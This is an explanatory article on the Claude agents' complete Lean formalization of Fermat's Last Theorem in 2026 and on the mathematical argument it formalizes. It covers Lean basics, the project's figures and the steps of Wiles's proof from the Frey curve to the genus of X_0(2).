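# Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

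## Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean and the announcement of September 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete version of their proof that a computer can check from the axioms up. Dozens of copies of Claude, the company's language model, wrote it in the programming language Lean over eleven days in August. The announcement also provided evidence of how much of this kind of work AI systems can now do by themselves.

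Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim around 1637 in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, adding that he had a marvellous proof that the margin was too small to hold. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) considers it very unlikely that he had a correct proof, given that nobody found one for the next 350 years. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 gold marks drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year, according to Anthropic's announcement. Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed an error that he needed about a year to repair. He published the corrected argument in 1995 as two papers. According to *Germain and Her Fearless Attempt to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem* (2019), the main paper, by Wiles alone, has 109 pages and its companion, written with Taylor, has 20. Together they make up the 129 pages usually cited for the proof.

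### Proofs that a computer can check

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof in a language in which a computer can check every step. When an AI system does the rewriting, the process is called autoformalization. The software that checks the proof is called a proof assistant. Mathematicians have adopted Lean, now in its fourth version, more widely than other proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013.

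Lean is also a programming language, and like many others it gives every expression a type. The number 5 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A function that doubles a number has the type ℕ → ℕ, and Lean rejects a program that feeds it a piece of text. The idea that turns this into a tool for mathematics is the Curry–Howard correspondence: a statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or term, of that type. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, their paper on the platform that the Claude agents used, put this at the centre of how the platform accepts work. To check a proof is to check a type. Here is a complete example:

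```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The brackets on the first line contain the theorem's assumptions: two propositions `p` and `q`, and a proof `h` of "p and q". The claim, "q and p", follows the last single colon. The second line is the proof, a pair made of the half of `h` that proves `q` followed by the half that proves `p`. If the halves were in the other order, the pair would have the type `p ∧ q` instead of the claimed `q ∧ p`, and Lean would report an error. Similarly, a proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of `p` into a proof of `q`.

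People and language models rarely write long terms in full. They write short commands, called tactics, and Lean assembles the term from them. The code that does this is large and may well have bugs. But every finished term then goes to the kernel, a small core program that works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. This check is the same whether a person or a language model produced the term. A faulty tactic can waste time, but only a fault in the kernel could let a wrong term through.

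Some assumptions have to remain at the bottom. Most formalized mathematics in Lean rests on three, the standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes two objects equal in a quotient once the given relation links them, which is the formal counterpart of treating 1/2 and 2/4 as one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one. It is Lean's form of the axiom of choice, and with the other two it yields the law that every statement is either true or false.

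Anyone can add more axioms, including contradictory ones, so a Lean proof is only as trustworthy as the axioms it uses. The command `#print axioms` lists them for any theorem. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed why people should check this list. The firm had found a bug in a Lean function that extracts slices of text. For a one-byte slice at a very large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. One can prove both results using `native_decide`, a feature that accepts the output of compiled code as evidence. An empty string then equals a non-empty one, and from this contradiction anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor showed blue checkmarks, but the axiom list had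 a fourth entry, for the trust placed in the compiler. Trail of Bits stress that the kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the function within five days of the report.

Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it compiles the file with a warning. This is useful in a big project because people can build on a statement before anybody has proved it, but a finished proof contains no `sorry`. *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a problem page on Lean's website, gives the theorem as a one-line statement with the warning that it uses `sorry`.

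Anthropic's proof builds on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. New projects can import Mathlib's definitions, such as that of the real numbers, and its proved theorems instead of writing them again.

### The theorem in Lean

Mathlib contained the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem well before anybody had a formal proof of it. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* builds it in layers: a version for any number system and any one exponent, then a version for the natural numbers, then the full theorem `FermatLastTheorem` for all exponents from 3 upwards. With the layers unfolded, it is one line:

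```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The sign `∀` means "for all", so the line begins "for every n that is at least 3". `∀ a b c : ℕ` means "and for all natural numbers a, b and c", with the colon giving their type. Each arrow means "implies", so `a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 →` means "if none of the three is zero, then". The sign `^` means a power, and the line ends with the claim that the sum of the two powers on the left does not equal the power on the right.

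Every condition is necessary. Without `n ≥ 3` the statement is false, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. It is also false with the real numbers in place of ℕ, because $1^3 + 1^3$ is the cube of the cube root of 2. Mathlib's notes on the definition include both counterexamples. If zero were allowed, $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$ would be a solution for every positive $n$.

The line is also a type, and a proof of the theorem is a term of that type. This term is a function that takes an exponent, three numbers, and proofs that these meet the conditions, and returns a proof that the equation does not hold. In Lean, `x ≠ y` abbreviates "x = y implies False", so the function would turn any supposed solution of Fermat's equation into a contradiction.

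Larger proofs grow by stacking theorems of this sort. An early step in the human-led formalization at Imperial College London, which appears in Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, has this statement:

```lean
theorem FermatLastTheorem.of_p_ge_5
  (H : ∀ p ≥ 5, Nat.Prime p → FermatLastTheoremFor p) : FermatLastTheorem
```

The theorem holds for all exponents if it holds for every prime exponent from 5 up, which is the hypothesis `H`. The next step is to prove `H` from other statements, then to prove those, and so on until the proof relies only on results already in Mathlib.

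The kernel checks whether the proof matches the Lean statement. People have to judge whether that statement is faithful, meaning that it means the same as the mathematical claim. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI-written statement can omit a hypothesis, or be vacuously true, and still have a valid proof. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) notes that an elementary statement seldom causes much concern, while one that builds on complex machinery needs a careful audit. Fermat's Last Theorem is among the most elementary of the famous theorems. The line above mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader who understands it has already done most of the audit.

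The Claude agents worked towards a close variant, with positive integers and $n > 2$. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from Claude's reasoning, adds that the finished project also derives Mathlib's version from this variant. The final theorem relies only on the three standard axioms, and there is no `sorry` in its proof or the results it depends on.

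### Why 129 pages became millions of lines

A printed proof is short largely because it can cite results proved in other publications. Wiles, for instance, could cite a theorem of Barry Mazur's in one line. Mazur's 1977 paper, one of the sources the Lean proof had to cover, is 154 journal pages long, more than the two 1995 papers combined. A formalization can cite only results that have already been formalized, and Mathlib lacked most of the number theory needed. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the Imperial College project, refers to thousands of pages of literature.

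Printed proofs also leave gaps for the reader to fill. Some are steps an expert finds obvious, and others are so small that a mathematician would not see a step at all. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2024), an earlier formalization that covers one family of prime exponents, gives a good example. The proof uses a complex number ζ, one of whose powers is 1. On paper, the same symbol is used throughout. In Lean, ζ may be an element of a field, an element of the ring of integers inside that field, or an invertible element of that ring. These are three different types, and the code has to convert between them repeatedly.

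According to Anthropic's figures, the 13 million lines of Claude's proof also include about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate, which contains no mathematics.

### A goal thirty years old

The idea of checking Wiles's proof by computer is older than the published proof. In November 1994, after reading that Wiles had fixed the error, Meglicki (1994) suggested in *Wiles' proof of the Fermat Theorem* that verifying the proof would be the "ideal Holy Grail" for fellow enthusiasts of QED, a proposed system for computer-checked mathematics. People usually cite a later proposal by the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra, who posed the formalization of Wiles's proof as a problem in 2005.

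Fermat's Last Theorem is on a "top 100" list of theorems from 1999. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a well-known web page, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, which tracks how many of them have a formal proof in some proof assistant. Wiedijk did not draw up the list and calls it "rather arbitrary". It opens with the irrationality of the square root of 2 and closes with Descartes' rule of signs. Buzzard (2022), in *Formalising Fermat*, called some of the items completely trivial and placed most of the others at undergraduate or master's level. At that time 98 of the 100 were done. Fermat's Last Theorem was the obvious outlier, and before the run, Lean's website described it as the last remaining item. Wiedijk's page now shows 100%, which completes a benchmark that formalizers had followed for some twenty years. This does not mean that mathematics is nearly all formalized. The same page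 has a section for theorems that readers complain are missing from the list, among them the Poincaré conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups.

### The announcement and its numbers

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also runs a group at Columbia University, began the run to find out whether Claude could make progress on the theorem at all. It went further than Peng expected. The run started in the early hours of 7 August 2026, and the last open statement was proved at about 10 pm US Eastern time on 17 August. Agents, which are running copies of a language model that use tools and take many steps towards a goal, did the work. They shared their results through Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to the Columbia lab DAPLab (2026).

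The agents ran on a model that was not available to the public. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and says the total output was about six billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). People on the team occasionally commented on priorities. According to Anthropic's timeline, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

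Several totals for the proof are in circulation, and they are easy to mix up. Those below come from Anthropic's timeline, except 13.4 million, which is Buzzard's figure on Xena.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| about 30,300 theorems | everything proved on the platform by the close of the run |
| 29,511 theorems | those that the final theorem uses |
| about 533,000 lemmas | small supporting results inside individual proof files |
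| about 10.5 million lines | the code checked in August, without generated boilerplate |
| about 13 million lines | the same code with the boilerplate |
| over 13.4 million lines | the published code, as Buzzard reported it on 4 September |
| 13.5 million lines | Claude's own count, about two weeks after the run |

So the agents proved roughly 800 theorems that the final argument did not need, and the "29,500" in the announcement is 29,511 rounded. The line counts differ by about 4%. Anthropic ties the figure of 13 million to the version checked in August, and the other two figures are later, so the difference is probably due to changes to the files in between. Claude later counted the theorems in the proof and again got 29,511. None of the line counts includes Mathlib. The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib according to the announcement, and six times as long according to Claude's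 assessment. Both ratios fit a Mathlib of a little over two million lines. Claude rightly cautions in its assessment that this is a raw count of differently built things and does not mean six times as much mathematics.

Anthropic wrote that the novelty lay in the verification, and nobody claimed new mathematics. The Lean proof follows a published exposition of Wiles's argument from 1995. Buzzard wrote on Xena that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing". He had already put his confidence in the original proof at 99.9%, and added that most number theorists would say 100%.

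## The mathematical argument that Claude wrote in Lean

Claude's proof is based on *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor that MathSciNet lists at 154 pages. The argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose Fermat's equation had a solution. One could then use it to build a particular elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's theorem links this curve to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then lets one replace the form with a much simpler one, and a short calculation shows that no form that simple exists, so the supposed solution can't exist either.

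*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares selected parts of the code with the exposition. It finds that the code takes this route but proves several of the deep theorems only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires.

### Reduction to prime exponents

Every whole number $n \ge 3$ is divisible by an odd prime or by 4. If $n = pm$, then a solution with exponent $n$ is also a solution with exponent $p$, because

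$$(a^m)^p + (b^m)^p = (c^m)^p.$$

A solution with exponent 15, for example, would give one with exponent 5, made of the cubes of the original numbers. So it is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4 and for odd prime exponents. Buzzard recalls in *On the ingredients for Fermat* that Fermat settled exponent 4 and Euler settled exponent 3 by elementary arguments, which leaves the primes from 5 up. Mathlib already had this reduction and the proofs for exponents 3 and 4.

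The next step is to tidy the supposed solution. Dividing out common factors leaves $a$, $b$ and $c$ with no prime in common, and then exactly one of them is even. If negative numbers are allowed, any term can move to the other side of the equation, because $p$ is odd and so $(-c)^p = -c^p$. The terms can therefore be arranged so that $b$ is even and $a$ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the blueprint of the Imperial College London project, calls the tidied solution a Frey package. Claude's proof took this opening from the blueprint.

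### The Frey curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation $y^2 = $ (a cubic in $x$), where the cubic has no repeated root, together with one extra point "at infinity". In the 1980s Gerhard Frey drew attention to the curve

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

Nothing stops anyone from writing down such a curve for any two numbers. What is odd about this one shows up in its discriminant, a number that measures how close the roots of the cubic are to one another. For an equation of this shape, it is 16 times the product of the squared differences between the roots. The roots are $0$, $a^p$ and $-b^p$, so the differences are $a^p$, $b^p$ and $a^p + b^p$. By Fermat's equation, that last difference is itself a $p$-th power, $c^p$. The discriminant is therefore

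$$16\,(a^p)^2 (b^p)^2 (c^p)^2 = 16\,(abc)^{2p}.$$

A change of variables removes a factor of $2^{12}$ from the discriminant and leaves its smallest possible value, $\Delta = (abc)^{2p}/2^8$. Apart from its factors of 2, $\Delta$ is a perfect $p$-th power. If $p = 37$, every odd prime that divides $\Delta$ would divide it at least 74 times.

The curve degenerates at the primes that divide $\Delta$, meaning that two roots of the cubic become equal modulo each such prime. Because $a$, $b$ and $c$ share no factors, the three roots never all become equal modulo an odd prime, and the choice of $a$ and $b$ above ensures that the curve behaves equally mildly at 2. Such a curve is called semistable. A second number, the conductor $N$, is divisible by exactly the primes at which the curve degenerates. For a semistable curve, $N$ is the product of those primes, which here are the distinct primes that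 divide $abc$.

So the discriminant $\Delta$ is enormous and the conductor $N$ is small. Lecture notes from MIT compare this with Szpiro's conjecture, under which $\Delta$ should not grow much faster than $N^6$. For the Frey curve, $\Delta$ is at least roughly $N^{2p}$, so the conjecture would rule out the curve for large $p$. The notes call this only a sign that the curve is very strange, and the proof does not use the size of $\Delta$. It uses the fact that the exponents in $\Delta$ are multiples of $p$, which matters in Ribet's step.

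### Points of order p, and Mazur's theorem

The line through two points on an elliptic curve meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that third point in the $x$-axis gives the sum of the first two. The point at infinity is the zero for this addition. A nonzero point has order $p$ if adding $p$ copies of it together gives zero. With complex coordinates allowed, each elliptic curve has $p^2 - 1$ points of order $p$. Together with zero, they form a $p \times p$ grid whose points add like pairs of numbers modulo $p$.

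The coordinates of these points are algebraic numbers, which are roots of nonzero polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The algebraic numbers have many symmetries that preserve addition and multiplication, complex conjugation being the familiar one. Together, these symmetries form the absolute Galois group of the rationals. Each symmetry permutes the points of the grid and preserves their addition, so a $2 \times 2$ matrix modulo $p$ describes its effect. The rule that assigns each symmetry its matrix is the curve's mod $p$ Galois representation, written $\bar\rho_p$.

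The matrices for the prime 2 are easy to work out. The points of order 2 on the Frey curve are those with $y = 0$, and their $x$-coordinates are $0$, $a^p$ and $-b^p$. These are integers, so every symmetry fixes them and every matrix is the identity. For larger primes the matrices contain much more information.

The representation is reducible if the grid has a line of $p$ points through zero that every symmetry maps to itself, and irreducible otherwise. The rest of the proof needs $\bar\rho_p$ to be irreducible for the Frey curve, and the argument for this uses Mazur's 1977 work. If $\bar\rho_p$ were reducible, semistability would produce a rational point of order $p$ on either the Frey curve or a closely related curve. But Mazur proved that a rational point of prime order on an elliptic curve over the rationals can only have order 2, 3, 5 or 7. The usual textbook argument also rules out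 5 and 7 by counting points. Zero and the points of order 2 give the Frey curve four rational points, so a rational point of order $p$ would bring the total to at least $4p$, which is 20 or more. Mazur's theorem allows at most 16 rational points of finite order.

People usually cite Mazur's 1978 paper on isogenies for this step. According to Anthropic's timeline, Claude's proof used the argument from the 1977 paper instead, which Claude discovered when a reviewer's remark led it to reread the finished proof. The argument uses the modular curve $X_0(p)$, whose points represent elliptic curves with a chosen subgroup of order $p$. The curve also has two cusps, $0$ and $\infty$, where the elliptic curves degenerate.

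Any curve has an associated group, its Jacobian, in which one can take the difference of two points. Mazur found a quotient of the Jacobian of $X_0(p)$, the Eisenstein quotient, that has only finitely many rational points. Suppose an elliptic curve has a rational point of order $p$, and let $x$ be the corresponding point of $X_0(p)$.

1. Modulo 3, the point $x$ coincides with the cusp $\infty$. Modulo some other prime, it coincides with the cusp $0$.
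2. The differences $x - \infty$ and $x - 0$ give rational points of the Eisenstein quotient. There are finitely many of those, so both have finite order.
3. Rational points of finite order do not collapse to zero modulo these primes unless they were zero already. So both differences are zero in the quotient.
4. Then $0 - \infty$ is zero there too. But Mazur also showed that this difference keeps its full order in the quotient, and that the order is the numerator of $(p-1)/12$ in lowest terms.

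This is a contradiction whenever the numerator is greater than 1.

| $p$ | $(p-1)/12$ | Order of $0 - \infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 4/3 | 4 |
| 19 | 3/2 | 3 |

The numerator is greater than 1 for every prime from 17 up, so the argument works for those primes and for 11. It proves nothing for 5, 7 or 13.

The agents also proved the case of points of order 19 by a more explicit method. An elliptic curve with such a point gives a solution of a certain polynomial equation, and a change of variables turns that solution into a rational point on the elliptic curve $y^2 + y = x^3 + x^2 - 9x - 15$. The only rational points on this curve are the point at infinity, $(5, 9)$ and $(5, -10)$, so few cases remain to be ruled out.

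### Modular forms, and what it means for a curve to be modular

A modular form of weight 2 and level $N$ is a smooth complex function $f$, defined on the complex numbers $z$ with positive imaginary part, that satisfies

$$f\!\left(\frac{\alpha z + \beta}{\gamma z + \delta}\right) = (\gamma z + \delta)^2 f(z)$$

for all whole numbers with $\alpha\delta - \beta\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma$ divisible by $N$. (There is also a growth condition.) The choice $\alpha = \beta = \delta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$ gives $f(z + 1) = f(z)$, so $f$ repeats itself and one can write it as a series in $q = e^{2\pi i z}$. A cusp form is one that vanishes at all the cusps, so in particular its series has no constant term. The smaller the level, the more symmetries $f$ must have, and the fewer such functions there are.

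The important cusp forms are the eigenforms. Each prime $\ell$ has an operation on cusp forms called the Hecke operator $T_\ell$, and an eigenform is a non-zero cusp form that every Hecke operator multiplies by a number. If one scales the eigenform so that its series starts with $q$, the number for $T_\ell$ is the coefficient of $q^\ell$.

On the face of it, none of this has anything to do with elliptic curves. Here is the standard first example of the connection. The curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2$ has only one bad prime, 11. At level 11 there is an eigenform

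$$f = q\prod_{n \ge 1}(1 - q^n)^2(1 - q^{11n})^2 = q - 2q^2 - q^3 + 2q^4 + q^5 + 2q^6 - 2q^7 - \dots$$

One can count the solutions of the curve's equation modulo a prime $\ell$, including the point at infinity, and subtract the count from $\ell + 1$.

| Prime $\ell$ | Points modulo $\ell$ | $\ell + 1$ minus points | Coefficient of $q^\ell$ in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
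| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

The agreement continues for every prime other than 11. An elliptic curve is modular if an eigenform matches it in this way. The exposition defines modularity more geometrically, through maps between curves, while Claude's Lean code defines it by matching coefficients. Asher says the Lean definition requires an eigenform of weight 2 and some level whose coefficients equal the curve's counts at every good prime that does not divide the level.

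The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was that every elliptic curve over the rationals is modular. Wiles, in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, proved it for all semistable curves, including the Frey curve. Fermat's Last Theorem does not depend on the remaining cases, which took other mathematicians another few years to prove. Darmon (2007), in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*, credits their proof to Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Diamond and Taylor.

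Galois representations connect the two sides. For each good prime $\ell \neq p$, there is a symmetry called Frobenius that acts like raising to the $\ell$-th power. The trace of its matrix under $\bar\rho_p$ is $\ell + 1$ minus the number of points, modulo $p$. Eigenforms also have Galois representations, in which the trace of Frobenius is the coefficient of $q^\ell$. Proving that a curve is modular therefore means proving that its representations come from eigenforms.

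### A start at the prime 3

Proving this for a whole family of curves seems to require a starting point, and Wiles found one at the prime 3. *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994) explains that Wiles used a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell to reduce modularity to a statement about lifting, described below.

There are 48 invertible $2 \times 2$ matrices modulo 3. Treating each matrix as the same as its negative gives the group of all rearrangements of four things. This group is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in stages from commutative groups, which is also why equations of degree 4 have a formula for their roots. The 48 matrices have counterparts with complex entries that multiply in the same way, and using these turns the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve into a complex one. Langlands and Tunnell had shown that complex representations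 of this type come from modular forms of weight 1. Multiplying such a form by a suitable weight-1 series that is congruent to 1 modulo 3 raises the weight to 2 without changing the form modulo 3. So if $\bar\rho_3$ is irreducible, it comes from a modular form.

The same trick fails at 5 because the matrices there, when multiples of one another are counted as the same, form the group of rearrangements of five things. This group is not solvable, which is also why equations of degree 5 have no general formula.

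The proof of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem is mostly analysis, which is very different from the algebra in the rest of the proof. One step in Anthropic's excerpts shows that a certain space $V$ of functions on a region $D$ of finite volume has finite dimension. Claude used an argument of Roger Godement's. Suppose that some constant $C$ satisfies $\max|\varphi| \le C\,\lVert\varphi\rVert$ for every function $\varphi$ in $V$, where $\lVert\varphi\rVert$ is the square root of the integral of $|\varphi|^2$ over $D$. Take functions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ in $V$ that are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Applying the inequality to a well-chosen combination of them gives $|\varphi_1(x)|^2 + \dots + |\varphi_n(x)|^2 \le C^2$ at every point $x$. The integral of the left side over $D$ is $n$, so $n \le C^2\,\mathrm{vol}(D)$, which bounds the dimension of $V$. Claude had been preparing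 to use a stronger property, compactness of an operator, and noticed that this step did not need it.

### The switch between 3 and 5

If $\bar\rho_3$ is reducible, the argument lacks its starting point. Wiles handled this case by using the points of order 5 and deducing modularity from that of a different curve.

Let $E$ be the curve in question, and suppose that its representation $\bar\rho_5$ is irreducible. The elliptic curves whose points of order 5 have the same Galois representation as those of $E$ form a family with one free rational parameter, so there are infinitely many. Wiles showed that one can choose a semistable curve $E'$ from the family for which $\bar\rho_3$ is irreducible. Then:

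1. $E'$ is modular, by the argument that starts at 3.
2. So the mod 5 representation of $E'$ comes from a modular form.
3. $E$ has the same mod 5 representation, so this too comes from a modular form.
4. The lifting argument, now at the prime 5, shows that $E$ is modular.

If $\bar\rho_3$ and $\bar\rho_5$ were both reducible, $E$ would have a subgroup of 15 points that every Galois symmetry preserves, and would correspond to a rational point on the modular curve $X_0(15)$. Apart from cusps there are only four such points, and none of them comes from a semistable curve. The trick depends on the primes being small, since the corresponding family for 7 does not have a free rational parameter.

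### Modularity lifting

At this stage, we know that the representation modulo 3 (or 5) comes from a modular form. This is much weaker than the modularity of $E$, because different numbers can agree modulo 3. We describe the argument for the prime 3; the argument for 5 has the same structure.

The symmetries also act on the points of order 9, 27, 81 and so on. Together, these actions give a representation $\rho$ by matrices whose entries are 3-adic integers, which can be reduced modulo any power of 3. Reducing the entries modulo 3 gives $\bar\rho_3$, so $\rho$ is called a lift of $\bar\rho_3$. There are many other lifts, and at least one of them comes from a modular form. The problem is to show that $\rho$ does too.

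Wiles's approach was to consider all suitable lifts at the same time, by means of two rings. (A ring is a system of objects that one can add, subtract and multiply.)

- The deformation ring $R$ describes every lift that behaves, at each prime, as a lift from a semistable curve with the right bad primes has to. The lifts with entries in a ring $A$ correspond exactly to the structure-preserving maps from $R$ to $A$.
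- The Hecke algebra $T$, which the Hecke operators generate, describes in the same way the lifts that come from modular forms.

Every modular lift is a lift, which gives a map from $R$ onto $T$. If this map loses no information, written $R = T$, then every suitable lift is modular. That includes $\rho$, so $E$ is modular.

Showing that the map loses nothing is the hardest part of the proof, and the gap in the 1993 version was in this step. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, points out that Taylor and Wiles's joint paper avoids the gap rather than closing it. Their new idea was to enlarge the problem deliberately. For each $n$, they chose a set of auxiliary primes, now called Taylor–Wiles primes, that leave remainder 1 when divided by $3^n$. They allowed lifts to behave more freely at these primes, which gave larger rings $R_n$ and $T_n$. The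 number $r$ of auxiliary primes is the same for all $n$.

As $n$ grows, finite pieces of these larger problems can be combined into a limiting problem, a process called patching. In the limit, $r$ variables are enough to generate the deformation ring, and the modular side is as large as a ring with $r$ independent variables. A ring with $r$ generators can only be that large if there are no relations between the generators, so the map from the deformation ring to the modular side is injective. Removing the auxiliary primes then gives $R = T$.

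The primes exist because of a density theorem, which guarantees that each kind of symmetry turns up as the Frobenius of infinitely many primes. The Lean proof includes Frobenius's version of this theorem. The argument also needs a certain cohomology group to vanish, because that group measures the obstruction to finding enough auxiliary primes. The usual reason it vanishes fails at the prime 5. In Anthropic's excerpts, Claude half remembers that 5 is special, recovers the reason, and checks that it doesn't break the argument. The obstruction could remain only if the group formed by the representation's matrices, with scalar multiples identified, had a cyclic quotient of order 4. In the cases where the usual reason fails, this group is either the group of all rearrangements of five things or the group of even ones, and neither has such a quotient.

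### Ribet's level lowering

The Frey curve is now known to be modular, and its eigenform can be taken at level $N$, the product of the primes that divide $abc$. This is not yet a contradiction, because $N$ can be large and there are many eigenforms at large levels.

The proof now returns to the exponent $p$ and to $\bar\rho_p$. In work published in 1990, Ribet proved that one can remove a prime $\ell$ from the level under certain conditions. If $\bar\rho_p$ comes from an eigenform of level $N$, it then also comes from one of level $N/\ell$. The new form only has to match the Frey curve modulo $p$. One condition for removing $\ell$ is that $\bar\rho_p$ is irreducible, which follows from Mazur's theorem. Another is that $\bar\rho_p$ looks, at $\ell$, as if $\ell$ were not a bad prime.

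The strange discriminant matters because of John Tate's simple description of a semistable curve near a bad prime $\ell$. Up to a minor twist, the curve's points are the non-zero $\ell$-adic numbers, where two numbers count as the same point if their ratio is a power of a fixed number $u$. The points of order $p$ come from the $p$-th roots of 1 and of $u$. The prime $\ell$ divides $u$ exactly as often as it divides $\Delta$. If this is a multiple of $p$ times, then $u = \ell^{pk}v$, where $\ell$ does not divide $v$, and $\sqrt[p]{u} = \ell^k\sqrt[p]{v}$. For $\ell \neq p$, the badness at $\ell$ then disappears from $\bar\rho_p$. When $\ell = p$, a similar statement holds in the language of finite flat group schemes.

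For the Frey curve, the exponent of every odd prime $\ell$ in $\Delta = (abc)^{2p}/2^8$ is a multiple of $2p$, so every odd prime can be removed from the level. If the primes dividing $abc$ were 2, 3, 5 and 7, the level would fall from 210 to 70, then to 14 and finally to 2. The prime 2 cannot be removed, because if 2 divides $b$ exactly $k$ times, its exponent in $\Delta$ is $2pk - 8$, which is never a multiple of $p$ for $p \ge 5$.

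Ribet's own proof compares ordinary modular curves with Shimura curves, which come from quaternion algebras (four-dimensional number systems in which the order of multiplication matters). The comparison lets one exchange the roles of two primes in the level. It involves the supersingular elliptic curves modulo a prime, a finite list of exceptional curves. By a formula of Martin Eichler's, the sum of $1/(\text{number of symmetries})$ over the supersingular curves modulo $\ell$ is $(\ell - 1)/24$. One of the agents' test cases used the prime 11, for which the formula gives $10/24 = 5/12$. There are two supersingular curves modulo 11, with 4 and 6 symmetries, and $1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12$.

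### Nothing at level 2

The steps so far construct an eigenform of weight 2 and level 2 from a solution of Fermat's equation. The remaining step is to prove that no such eigenform exists.

If $f$ is a cusp form of weight 2 and level $N$, the expression $f(z)\,dz$ does not change under the symmetries in the definition, so it defines a differential on the modular curve $X_0(N)$. Every differential without poles arises in this way. Seen over the complex numbers, $X_0(N)$ is a closed surface, and the dimension of its space of such differentials is its genus, the number of holes. Counting cusp forms therefore comes down to counting holes, for which there is a formula:

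$$g = 1 + \frac{\mu}{12} - \frac{\nu_2}{4} - \frac{\nu_3}{3} - \frac{\nu_\infty}{2}.$$

For a prime level $N$, the terms are as follows.

- $\mu = N + 1$, which is 3 for $N = 2$.
- $\nu_2$ is the number of solutions of $x^2 + 1 = 0$ modulo $N$. Modulo 2 there is one, $x = 1$.
- $\nu_3$ is the number of solutions of $x^2 + x + 1 = 0$ modulo $N$. Modulo 2 there are none, since both 0 and 1 give 1.
- $\nu_\infty$ is the number of cusps, which is 2.

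So the genus of $X_0(2)$ is

$$1 + \frac{3}{12} - \frac{1}{4} - \frac{0}{3} - \frac{2}{2} = 0.$$

The surface is a sphere, so the space of cusp forms contains only zero. This is a contradiction, because an eigenform cannot be zero. As a check on the formula, level 11 has $\mu = 12$, $\nu_2 = \nu_3 = 0$ and two cusps, which gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and matches the single eigenform in the example above.

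Number theorists now apply the same sequence of steps, called the modular method, to other equations. Billerey's *Introduction to the Modular Method* surveys the method with Fermat's Last Theorem as the main case. Fermat's equation leads to one of the few levels with no eigenforms, but many other equations lead to levels that have them, and then the argument needs a further idea.

### The small exponents

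Mazur's argument, in the form Claude used, does not work for exponents 5, 7 and 13. Buzzard, who compiled the code, wrote on Xena that the main argument works only for $p \ge 17$ and that an earlier formalization covers all smaller exponents. That formalization is the work of Best and colleagues on regular primes.

Regular primes come from an older attack on the theorem by Ernst Kummer. With a complex number $\zeta \neq 1$ that satisfies $\zeta^p = 1$, one can factor the left side of Fermat's equation completely:

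$$a^p + b^p = (a + b)(a + \zeta b)(a + \zeta^2 b)\cdots(a + \zeta^{p-1}b).$$

If numbers built from $\zeta$ had unique factorization into primes, as the whole numbers do, and the factors on the right had no common factor, each of them would have to be a $p$-th power times a unit (a divisor of 1). Kummer could derive a contradiction from that. But unique factorization often fails. The class number measures how badly it fails, and is 1 when factorization is unique. Kummer realized that the argument still works when $p$ does not divide the class number, and such primes are called regular. For $p = 23$ the class number is 3, so factorization is not unique, but 23 is regular because it does not divide 3. The first irregular prime is 37, for which the class number is also 37.

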